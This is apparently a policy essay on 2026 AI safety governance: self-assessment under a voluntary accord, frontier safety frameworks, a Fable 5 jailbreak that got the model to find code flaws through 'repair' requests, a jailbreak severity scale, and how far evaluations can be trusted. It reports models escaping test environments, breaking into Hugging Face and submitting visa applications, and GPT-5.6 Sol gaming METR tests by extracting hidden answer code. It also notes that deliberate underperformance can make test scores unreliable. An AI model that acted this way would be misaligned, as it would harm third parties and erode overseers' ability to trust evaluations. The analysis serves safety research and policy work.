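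The accord's biggest omission is a shared threshold of capability or risk above which a signatory must hold back a model. Without one, an auditor could truthfully report that every control works as designed even if the design tolerates far too much risk. Findings from the four layers also go to the board, not to the public. The accord sets no penalties, and Trump described it only as "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amazon and Microsoft have not signed the accord.

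The companies have since agreed on dates with the Super Intelligence Force, a government task force chaired by the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that each company will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each will set minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. An auditor hired in December may therefore wait a month for standards to audit against, and has no deadline for finishing the audit.

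In October the task force went beyond reports to company boards and told AI companies to report rogue behaviour by their models and fix it immediately (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The instruction was a response to an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. The task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). After the June order against Anthropic, companies had reason to take this seriously. American developers thus assess their own models, but the government may overrule them by standards it has not announced.

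The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and the accord says "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law later. If Congress does so, six large companies will have drafted rules for everyone else, which is close to what Sacks fears from Amodei's plan.

### How three developers set and change their thresholds

Because the accord has no shared threshold, each company decides in its own framework what counts as too dangerous. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. In each, the company lists dangerous capabilities, tests for them and promises stronger safeguards when a model reaches a threshold.

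Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and elects some of its directors.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework defines two capability levels. A "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing one. A "Critical" model could open entirely new routes, and needs safeguards even during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leadership decides on individual models and changes to the framework. A board committee oversees the process.

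Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework defines "critical capability levels" and sets alert thresholds below them so that the company has time to prepare. Its internal review bodies judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

When a model has reached or approached one of these thresholds, its developer has usually added safeguards and then released it. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, so it released the model under stricter protections. In July OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. In August Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think with additional protections after the model reached an alert threshold for such weapons. All three companies took precautions before anyone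 had proved the danger, which is good evidence for self-assessment.

When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, it wrote that its policy had not required this. In his November essay, Amodei disclosed that the company had recently pushed back its releases and delayed training its next model by six weeks, as VandeHei and Allen note. They also cite a report that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. Developers can clearly be stricter than their written policies, but outsiders cannot count on caution that a company is free to abandon.

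The companies have both tightened and loosened their policies. In 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list of dangers, while OpenAI removed persuasion from its own. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that it announced the change and judged that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders.

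Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards could not keep up with its models. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. This may well be right, but it is a serious problem for self-assessment, because no company's own threshold can be a firm limit if whether it is wise to stop depends on what rivals do. California can penalise Anthropic for breaking its published policy, but cannot stop it from adopting a weaker one. Amodei himself now writes that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

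### Commercial pressure, reputation and liability

A company can know about a danger and still not act on it. In 2026 an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Duball summarises a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had months earlier ignored staff concerns about its models' security. According to company emails, executives had called for faster testing, which went ahead without appropriate security checks. A regulator would have known less about the models than OpenAI's staff did, but would have had no commercial reason to hurry.

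Sacks thinks companies worried about the pace of AI should simply slow down. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI that the easiest way to avoid creating superintelligence was to agree not to create it (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). But he also rejected their request for an antitrust waiver, which he said would let them "form a cartel". A company that slows down alone may lose customers to rivals, but an agreement to slow down together could break antitrust law.

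Amodei accepts that competition can lower safety standards, but thinks reputation can counteract this. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few recruits have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. This is plausible, though the evidence is the recollection of a chief executive whose company benefits from the story. Trump also relies on reputation. "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake," he said, according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*.

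A company's reputation can suffer only from what people find out. Companies do sometimes publish embarrassing facts, and Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed cases in which their models got out of test environments. But the public learned of the warnings inside OpenAI from emails that reporters had seen, and the accord would not require a company to publish such warnings.

Sacks relies more on product liability, under which people harmed by a defective product can sue its maker. He objects that a government approval process would supersede it. This can happen, as in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), where the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device barred many state-law claims against its manufacturer. Congress could avoid this by stating in an AI statute that approval is no defence.

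From 9 December 2026, the EU will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability. People who sue will not have to prove that the developer was careless, though they must still show that a defect caused their loss. This liability will supplement the EU's regulation under the AI Act, not replace it. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, wants the United States to use both liability and regulation.

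American developers already face some legal risk. OpenAI is fighting a class action over the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic warned investors in its stock-market prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said it was unclear which laws might apply to harm done by chatbots. That uncertainty could make a company careful, but it could also encourage the company to gamble that no court will hold it responsible.

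Even perfectly clear liability works poorly for the worst disasters, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a model with a 0.1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage, and a delay costing it $1 billion would remove the danger.

Expected damage to everyone = 0.001 × $5 trillion = $5 billion

Largest expected loss to the company = 0.001 × $500 billion = $0.5 billion

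The delay is worth five times its cost to society, but the company does better by releasing the model at once. If the possible damage were $500 billion or less, the company could in principle pay for all of it, and liability would give it the right incentive. Liability is therefore a reasonable substitute for required government approval when the danger is an ordinary break-in, but not when it is a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer.

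## Whether danger is judged by what a model can do or by what it adds

Anyone who assesses a model has to decide what to compare it with. One approach is to set a level of ability and restrict every model that reaches it. The other is to compare the model with the tools attackers already have, and restrict it only if it would add much to them. In June 2026 the administration mostly took the first approach and Anthropic the second, so they could disagree about whether the same jailbreak was an emergency.

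### What Amazon's researchers found

Katie Moussouris, the security expert to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's paper, gives the fullest public description of it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She writes that the researchers used open-source programs with publicly known flaws, and new code with flaws they had planted. They asked Fable 5 to review this code for security problems, and it refused. They then asked it to repair the code, and it did, which meant finding the flaws first. Finally, they took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test whether the repairs work.

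Anthropic adds that in one case Fable 5 produced code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Moussouris mentions only the test scripts, but both may be describing the same code, since a good way to test a repair is to try the attack it should stop.

Moussouris set up the Pentagon's first bug bounty and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department. But Anthropic picked her, and she wrote that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read the paper. Her review may also have made matters worse. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) cites an Axios report that the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat", a label that is unrelated to what she said about the code.

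Amazon has said little about the jailbreak. Its main public account, AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, by Amy Herzog, the security chief of its cloud business, does not describe it. Herzog writes that the most important purpose of the safeguards is to keep adversaries from doing "deep vulnerability research", and that with the latest safeguards Fable 5 does not give adversaries "significant new security capabilities". Finding known and planted flaws is not deep research, so the published example was weak by her standard, although she may have worried about what else the method could be used for.

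The government has said even less about the technical facts. The administration described the finding as a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner", according to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from a Washington security think tank. That describes who reported the jailbreak, not how serious it was. According to GovConWire, when Lutnick lifted the controls, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", but he gave no results.

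### The comparison with weaker models

Anthropic answered Amazon's report by trying the same tasks on other models. It says that many less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It also lists eight models that reproduced the exploit demonstration in its tests: five of its own (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, and Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.7. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, so if the comparison is right, an attacker could have got this demonstration from a model far less powerful than Fable 5.

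The security experts who signed June's open letter agreed. They wrote that models like Mythos are good at finding flaws and writing exploits but "not uniquely good at these tasks", and that GPT-5.5, Kimi and Anthropic's older models could review code in a similar way. Many signatories defend networks for a living and wanted their tools back, but they also know from daily use what the other models can do.

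Anthropic's comparison leaves out how often each model succeeded. Two models may both be able to find a flaw, but an attacker would much rather have one that finds it every time than one that finds it once in 50 tries.

Amazon's choice of code creates a bigger gap. Known and planted flaws let the researchers check the model's answers and show that a safeguard had failed, but they were poorly suited to measuring how much capability the failure had released. If Haiku can find a flaw too, the test doesn't measure Fable 5's ability to find flaws that other models can't. To measure that, a tester would apply the same method to difficult code with unpublished flaws and compare Fable 5 with its rivals. Anthropic says that the method exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models, but it does not describe such a test.

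The missing test matters because Anthropic agrees that the underlying model is exceptional. It describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than every other model and all but the most skilled people. Kahn explains that Mythos stood out because it could find several flaws by itself and combine them into a whole attack. He adds that the jailbreak, as Moussouris describes it, did not unlock this ability. The experts' judgment of "not uniquely good" is probably true of routine code review but less so of long attacks.

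Officials seem to have been thinking about the long attacks. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, the administration reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. Officials also had reason to fear what the model could do without its safeguards. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that, according to Senator Mark Warner, the head of the National Security Agency told him Mythos had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours in a test. The newsletter adds that several people consider the story exaggerated.

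Anthropic judged the jailbreak by what the researchers had got the model to produce, while officials judged it by what others might get it to produce. Both concerns were reasonable, and repeating the experiment on harder code could have addressed them. CNAS recommended something similar in June. It wanted CAISI and the NSA to reproduce each reported jailbreak and its variants, and to test them on models from across the industry.

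### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic's defence of the original safeguards depends on their safety margin, the probably harmless requests that they block along with the dangerous ones. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Because of the margin, someone can get past the safeguards and still not get help with anything dangerous.

Anthropic ranks a jailbreak as minor, below narrow and universal ones, if it unlocks only requests inside the margin or sometimes ambiguous ones. The company put every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June in this group. But someone who can unlock those requests may also be able to unlock requests beyond the margin, and Anthropic's classification covers only how far Amazon's researchers went.

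Anthropic considered the behaviour harmless but trained its new classifier to block it. In the fewer than 1% of cases that still get through, the company says, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards very strong, but it does not say that they confirmed the block rate of over 99%, as some reports claim. The researchers' finding also does not establish how much an attacker gains when the safeguards fail.

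The change made Fable 5 less useful to ordinary programmers, because more of their harmless requests now went to Opus 4.8. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* gives a rough measure of the effect. On Mercor's software engineering test, the restored Fable 5 solved 54.8% of tasks, about 10 percentage points fewer than in June. Opus 4.8 solved 45.3%, so Fable 5 lost about half of its lead over the older model. Its results on other professional work hardly changed.

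Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that any attempt "would only weaken the model for defense". She was wrong if she meant that Anthropic could not block the technique, but right about the side effects. If Anthropic's comparison is sound, the new classifier hindered people who write software much more than it hindered attackers, who could use Haiku instead. Its main benefit was probably helping to end the export controls.

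Anthropic soon relaxed its position. The Anthropic system card for Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, states that the model will look for flaws in source code for any user. Fable 5.1 is at least as good at hacking as its predecessor. Less than three months earlier, the government had restricted a model partly because researchers had got it to find flaws. Either the June behaviour was never very dangerous, or other tools had improved so much that the behaviour no longer stood out.

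### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In June, the industry had no scale for ranking jailbreaks. Anthropic published a draft of one in early July, which it had been working on with its Glasswing partners, including Amazon. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

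An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 goes to output that matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up, with severe consequences if misused.
- Breadth is the number of different targets and tasks on which the technique works. One that works on a single flaw scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
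- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets full marks, and one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher keeps confidential, scores 0.

The assessor adds up the scores to get a provisional level. But if the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, no matter how broad or easy it is. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example from each end of the scale. A public prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is CJS-4, while a database attack taught in common tutorials is CJS-0.

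Assessors may use their judgment to raise the provisional level but not to lower it. They might raise it if a narrow technique has produced one exceptionally dangerous flaw, if nobody can fix the problem soon, or if the jailbreak becomes worse in combination with others. This rule stops a developer from calculating a high score and then explaining it away. But a developer that wants a low level is most tempted to score the capability gain as zero at the start, and the rule does little to prevent that.

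The zero rule also makes the total score jump. If a jailbreak's scores on the other three axes add up to six, the assessor ignores all six points when the capability gain is 0, but the total is seven when the gain is 1. A small disagreement about the first axis can therefore move a jailbreak from the bottom of the scale to near the middle or above it. Some rule like this is necessary, because a technique that gives attackers nothing new is harmless even if everyone knows it. Multiplying the scores would have the same effect at zero without the jump.

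Anthropic illustrates the zero rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a very widely used logging tool. The flaw became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model shortly before then and got it to find Log4Shell, the capability gain would have been large, because no other tool could do so. Every security scanner now detects the flaw, so if someone jailbreaks a model today and gets exactly the same output, the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

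Log4Shell remained dangerous after it became public, and attackers kept using it against organisations that were slow to install the patch. A level of 0 means only that the jailbreak adds nothing to that danger.

### A score for the June finding

The scores below are the author's own, based on the public descriptions, and not a rating by Anthropic, Amazon or the government.

| Axis | Evidence | Author's score |
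|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models found the same flaws, and all eight models on Anthropic's list reproduced the exploit demonstration | Zero |
| Breadth | The technique worked on several flaws, but for one kind of task | Low |
| Ease of weaponization | The request was simple, but people had to turn the output into scripts by hand | Medium |
| Discoverability | A programmer could stumble on the technique, and Moussouris described it in public within days | High |

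The finding is rated CJS-0 because its capability gain is zero, which sets the rating to zero whatever the other scores are. Without that rule it would have scored some way above the bottom, mostly because it was so easy to discover. The rating therefore depends on the first row, capability gain, and the evidence in that row comes from the company that made the model.

If a test on harder code had shown that the same technique could get the model to find flaws no other model finds, the capability gain would be well above zero, and the other three scores would count. A simple jailbreak that unlocks rare abilities is about as bad as a jailbreak can be. Anyone who thought on 12 June that such a result was likely had a reason to worry, and the published examples do not remove that reason.

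Moussouris claimed that nobody can fix the behaviour, and gave this as a reason to leave the model alone. But the lack of a quick fix is one of Anthropic's grounds for raising a jailbreak's level on its scale. If the jailbreak adds no capability, her argument holds, because there is nothing worth fixing. If it does add capability, the lack of a fix makes the jailbreak more serious.

CNAS proposed a rival scale a few days before Anthropic's draft appeared. Officials would judge a jailbreak's universality, its depth (whether it works for one question, a conversation or a long automated task), the danger of the content it unlocks, and how many people can reproduce it. Depth is a useful addition, since Mythos's most worrying ability is carrying out long attacks by itself. On this scale too, the June finding would probably rank low for danger and high for ease of reproduction. CNAS puts abilities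 that are already available at the low end but has no rule that ends the assessment there.

In November the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, proposed a system for grading jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

### What the scale for software flaws teaches

These scales borrow from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the security industry has used for about two decades to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. CVSS gave software makers, their customers and regulators a common way to describe severity. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes its well-known faults at length.

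The main criticism of CVSS is that its base score measures how bad a flaw could be in theory, without considering whether anyone is exploiting it or whether attackers can reach the affected machine. Resilient Cyber cites research that found fixing flaws in order of CVSS severity works no better than fixing them in random order. Security teams now also use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. The US government's civilian cybersecurity agency no longer bases its repair deadlines on CVSS and instead uses a decision procedure that considers circumstances such as whether attackers are exploiting the flaw.

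Anthropic's scale avoids part of this fault because it measures capability gain, which changes with the state of the world. Log4Shell still has the maximum CVSS score of 10, years after its discovery, while a jailbreak that gets a model to find it today is rated CJS-0. But the scale doesn't account for where the model is running. Resilient Cyber points out that a jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot is very different from the same jailbreak of a model that controls a company's live systems.

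Experts can also disagree widely about a score. In one case the newsletter describes, the US standards agency gave a software flaw a CVSS score of 9.1, IBM gave it 7.7 and the research firm Volerion gave it 4.4. People have had 20 years to agree on how to use CVSS, and software flaws are easier to assess than an attacker's gain from a jailbreak, so a government should not tie a recall automatically to a CJS level. It could sensibly use the level to decide how quickly somebody must investigate.

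Resilient Cyber also argues that a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates will lack credibility, and would prefer that an established standards group run it. Its writer helped found one of the candidates, OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System, but the argument holds whoever makes it. Anthropic cleared its own model by applying its own scale to a comparison it had made itself. The result may well be correct, but someone outside the company needs to make that judgment.

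### The case for counting only what a model adds

The best reason to judge a model's danger by what it adds to existing tools is that withdrawing the model can remove only that added capability. If attackers can switch to an equally good tool, withdrawing the model doesn't reduce the harm they can do. But it does take a tool away from defenders, who are more likely to obey the rules.

Downloadable models make this argument stronger, because no government can recall them once people have copies. Moussouris expected many foreign and downloadable models to match Fable 5 and Mythos within months. Some evidence suggests that skilled teams can already come close. Resilient Cyber reports that AISLE, a startup in Prague, found 20 of 23 previously unknown flaws in three successive security releases of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. AISLE used widely available models, some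 of which anyone can run offline. AISLE and Mythos each found three flaws in the operating system FreeBSD.

However, AISLE's staff are specialists. A beginner could not do the same with the same models, so a stronger model that is easier to use might help them a great deal. What "existing tools" make possible therefore depends on the attacker. Anthropic's scale gives the highest scores to jailbreaks that help experts, which suits assessing attacks on well-defended targets. It may understate the danger of a jailbreak that lets thousands of unskilled people carry out ordinary break-ins.

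Judging by added danger also prevents a kind of unfairness that troubled the experts in June. CyberScoop notes that OpenAI's security product Daybreak could find and repair flaws in much the same way as Fable 5, but the order did not cover it. An official's explanation was that no rival reached the level of Mythos. That makes sense as a statement about the underlying models, but it doesn't explain why finding routine flaws was dangerous only when Fable 5 did it.

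### How the baseline rises

Judging a model by the danger it adds has a weakness, because each developer can argue that attackers would otherwise use a competitor's model. Suppose that three companies sell equally capable models. Attackers would carry out 100 successful break-ins a year if at least one of these models were available, but only 20 if they had just older tools. Withdrawing one model would prevent no break-ins, because attackers would switch to the other two. Each company could truthfully say that its model adds no danger, although together the three add 80 break-ins a year.

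The least careful developer then sets the standard for the others. In July the research organisation FAR.AI tried to jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or computer attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood these attempts, but that an attacker could get past those of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300. If Grok's jailbroken abilities count as an existing tool, a jailbreak of Fable 5 that unlocks the same abilities counts as adding no danger, and Anthropic has less reason to fix it. The developers of Grok could make the same argument by pointing to Gemini.

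Anthropic's draft leaves this possibility open. It measures capability gain against widely available tools, including other models, but does not specify whether an ability counts as available if people need a jailbreak to reach it. *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from the bug-bounty programme 0DIN, takes the opposite approach and scores a technique higher if it works on more companies' models. That makes sense for a technique that breaks safeguards everywhere at once, which could count as harmless for every model it affects under the zero rule.

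Small gains also add up. Suppose each new model makes attackers 5% more successful than the best tool before it, and a regulator restricts a model only if it adds more than 10%. After 15 releases, attackers are more than twice as successful as at the start (1.05^15 ≈ 2.08), but the regulator has restricted none of the models because each was below the threshold.

A developer could do this without rivals, by releasing a slightly stronger model each time and citing the last one as proof that the new one adds little. Five of the eight models in Anthropic's June comparison were its own. Nothing suggests that Anthropic planned this, and its older models were available to attackers. But a rule that counts a company's past releases in its favour gives the company a reason to release early.

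One correction is to count only the tools that a regulator cannot remove or make safer. That test excludes seven of the eight models in the June comparison, because the US government could have restricted GPT-5.5 or Haiku as easily as Fable 5. Kimi K2.7 remains because no US order could withdraw it worldwide. Anthropic says that Kimi found the same flaws and reproduced the demonstration, so even under this stricter test the June finding shows no capability gain. But that result depends on a single model, and an independent tester should have checked it.

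### Fixed limits and a frozen baseline

A regulator could avoid a rising baseline by ignoring what other models can do and requiring the same safeguards for every model with a named ability, such as carrying out a long attack on a defended network without human help. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes such a system. American agencies would define hazard levels for AI, modelled on the categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories, and the safeguards that each level requires. A developer could not avoid those safeguards by showing that its rivals' models had reached the same level.

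Anthropic already uses fixed limits for part of Fable 5's safeguards. Its classifiers are meant to block requests to write ransomware or sabotage a power station even if other models would help, because that help is far more useful to attackers than to defenders. For finding flaws, the company uses a relative test and aims to block help only with flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find. Anthropic's list of harmless uses includes repairing simple or already known flaws, which is close to what Amazon's researchers asked for. Its list of uses to block includes developing exploits, which is close to what they got in one case. A fixed limit would therefore have treated the exploit demonstration as a breach even though Haiku could produce it.

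Fixed limits go out of date, especially for hacking. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) warns that an ability that is advanced today may become a normal part of defence. A limit written in 2021 might have barred models from finding the Log4Shell vulnerability, and would now stop them from checking whether a hospital had patched it. Somebody would have to keep revising the limits, and at each review industry would press for looser ones by pointing to what other tools can do, reopening the argument about added danger.

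A regulator could instead freeze the baseline and compare each new model with the tools available on a fixed date, say 1 January 2026. In the earlier example, the second model would already exceed the limit, because two gains of 5% make 10.25%. But the comparison would become less useful over time. By 2030 almost any model would be far above the frozen baseline, including models that add nothing to what attackers could already download by then. The regulator would have to move the date forward, and each time it did, it would stop counting the danger that had built up since the previous date.

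An assessor could publish more than one of these measures, because they serve different purposes. A regulator deciding whether to withdraw a particular model should use its gain over tools that nobody can withdraw, which estimates what the withdrawal would achieve. The gain over a frozen baseline shows how much danger the industry as a whole has added. If that gain is high but each model adds little to the tools that nobody can withdraw, withdrawing one model would barely reduce the danger. The regulator should instead require better safeguards from all developers at once, or help hospitals and power companies repair their systems faster.

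The balance between fixed and relative limits should also depend on the danger. When a model finds a software flaw, someone can repair it, and every repair makes the same ability less useful to attackers. A regulator can therefore judge hacking ability mostly by what a model adds to a baseline that changes over time. People can't be protected against a new virus within days, so the danger from a model that can design one stays high even after a second model can do the same. For biological weapons, a regulator should set a fixed limit and hold every developer to it, including the second and third to reach it.

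## Whether current tests can support a decision to release or withdraw

A limit on what models may do, whether fixed or relative, is only as good as the test of whether a model exceeds it. All three approaches to assessment rely on such tests. Even a careful test can leave much unresolved, as the largest trial of whether AI helps beginners in a biology laboratory shows.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

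*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they tried to teach themselves the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence, working alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants received no instructions for the experiments and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

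The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The numbers are too small to conclude that AI didn't help. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, the rate with AI could plausibly be from about 1.6% to 17%. The result counts against AI having tripled novices' success rate, but it is compatible with a doubling.

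Because so few people in either group finished, the trial was unlikely to detect an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Given the rate they actually saw without AI, they calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Among people who attended regularly, the difference was 80% to 63%, which was significant. At 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. A statistical model that pooled all five of the trial's tasks estimated the benefit at about 1.4 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers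 turned to that model after they found that completion rates were low, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they registered in advance.

The trial may understate the danger, because a determined attacker would try harder than the participants did. Participants had four hours of training in how to use the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. But the researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and simplified the DNA task. On that task, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and reagents, and novices had little means of spotting the mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

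The models were also out of date when the results appeared. Participants began with systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and got GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. By the time the paper came out in February 2026, Anthropic had already released Opus 4.5. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as an estimate of the worst risk from frontier models. A study that takes eight weeks to run and six months to publish is too slow to be the basis for deciding whether to release a particular model, but it can show how far to trust quicker tests.

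One such quick test produced a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on biology problems on a computer, and access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The average score on one coding task rose from 0.167 to 0.778. The only exception was long virology questions, where AI made no clear difference. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different tasks. Together they suggest that models are much better at supplying knowledge than practical skill, and that a high score on a written test overstates what a beginner could do in a laboratory.

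### What high and low scores can prove

Testers can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but not that it lacks one. A model that does a dangerous task in a fair test has the ability, but a low score can result from refusals, poor prompting, a software fault or even deliberate underperformance, as well as from a lack of ability.

One successful jailbreak proves that a safeguard can be bypassed, but a hundred failed attempts don't show that the next one will fail. A developer that wants to release a model has to rely on the failed attempts, which are weaker evidence, because it is arguing that nobody found a problem.

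High scores can mislead too, if the model cheated. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June to find its "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. The model often exploited bugs in the test or used forbidden shortcuts. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The result depends almost entirely on how METR treats this behaviour:

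| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded, reasonably, that the model was not far beyond its rivals on software and research tasks, but it relied on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend instead of the test it had set out to run.

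The tests are also becoming too easy for the most capable models. A test cannot distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one if both complete nearly every task. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours in March, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She explains that the test had few very long tasks, and that METR had often guessed how long people would take on them instead of measuring it.

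The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the estimate for any single model. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is acceptable for forecasting but awkward for regulation, because applying a threshold requires knowing a particular model's horizon. If the limit were 24 hours, a model measured at 12 hours could plausibly be above it.

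METR extended its tests in November, and the full title of the report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, METR added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones that call for judgment. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. A computer can check whether a program runs, but only people can judge whether a research idea is good, and they are slow, expensive and tend to disagree. Designing a new biological weapon involves a lot of work that only people can judge.

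Scores also don't show how consistent a model is. A model that succeeds at a task 90% of the time has a 99.99% chance of succeeding at least once in four independent tries, but a 66% chance of succeeding all four times. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of success with 544 questions that are easy for people, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When credit required four correct answers to every variant in a group, the average fell to 86%. The worst model scored 80 percentage points lower under the strictest scoring than under the most lenient.

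These figures exaggerate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that some earlier model had got wrong. People got 91% of the original questions right. The difference between a model's best performance and its consistency still matters for safety. Someone looking for a software flaw can run a model 50 times and keep the one answer that works, since it is easy to check whether an exploit succeeds. A test of that risk should report the model's best performance. The novices in the Boston laboratory couldn't easily tell a good answer from a bad one, so the model's consistency mattered more for them. Consistency also matters for a classifier, which has to block dangerous requests every time.

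### What a clean safeguards test leaves open

Suppose that testers make 3,000 independent attempts to get past a safeguard, and that all of them fail. If each attempt has a probability p of succeeding, the chance of 3,000 failures in a row is (1 − p)^3,000. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^3,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%

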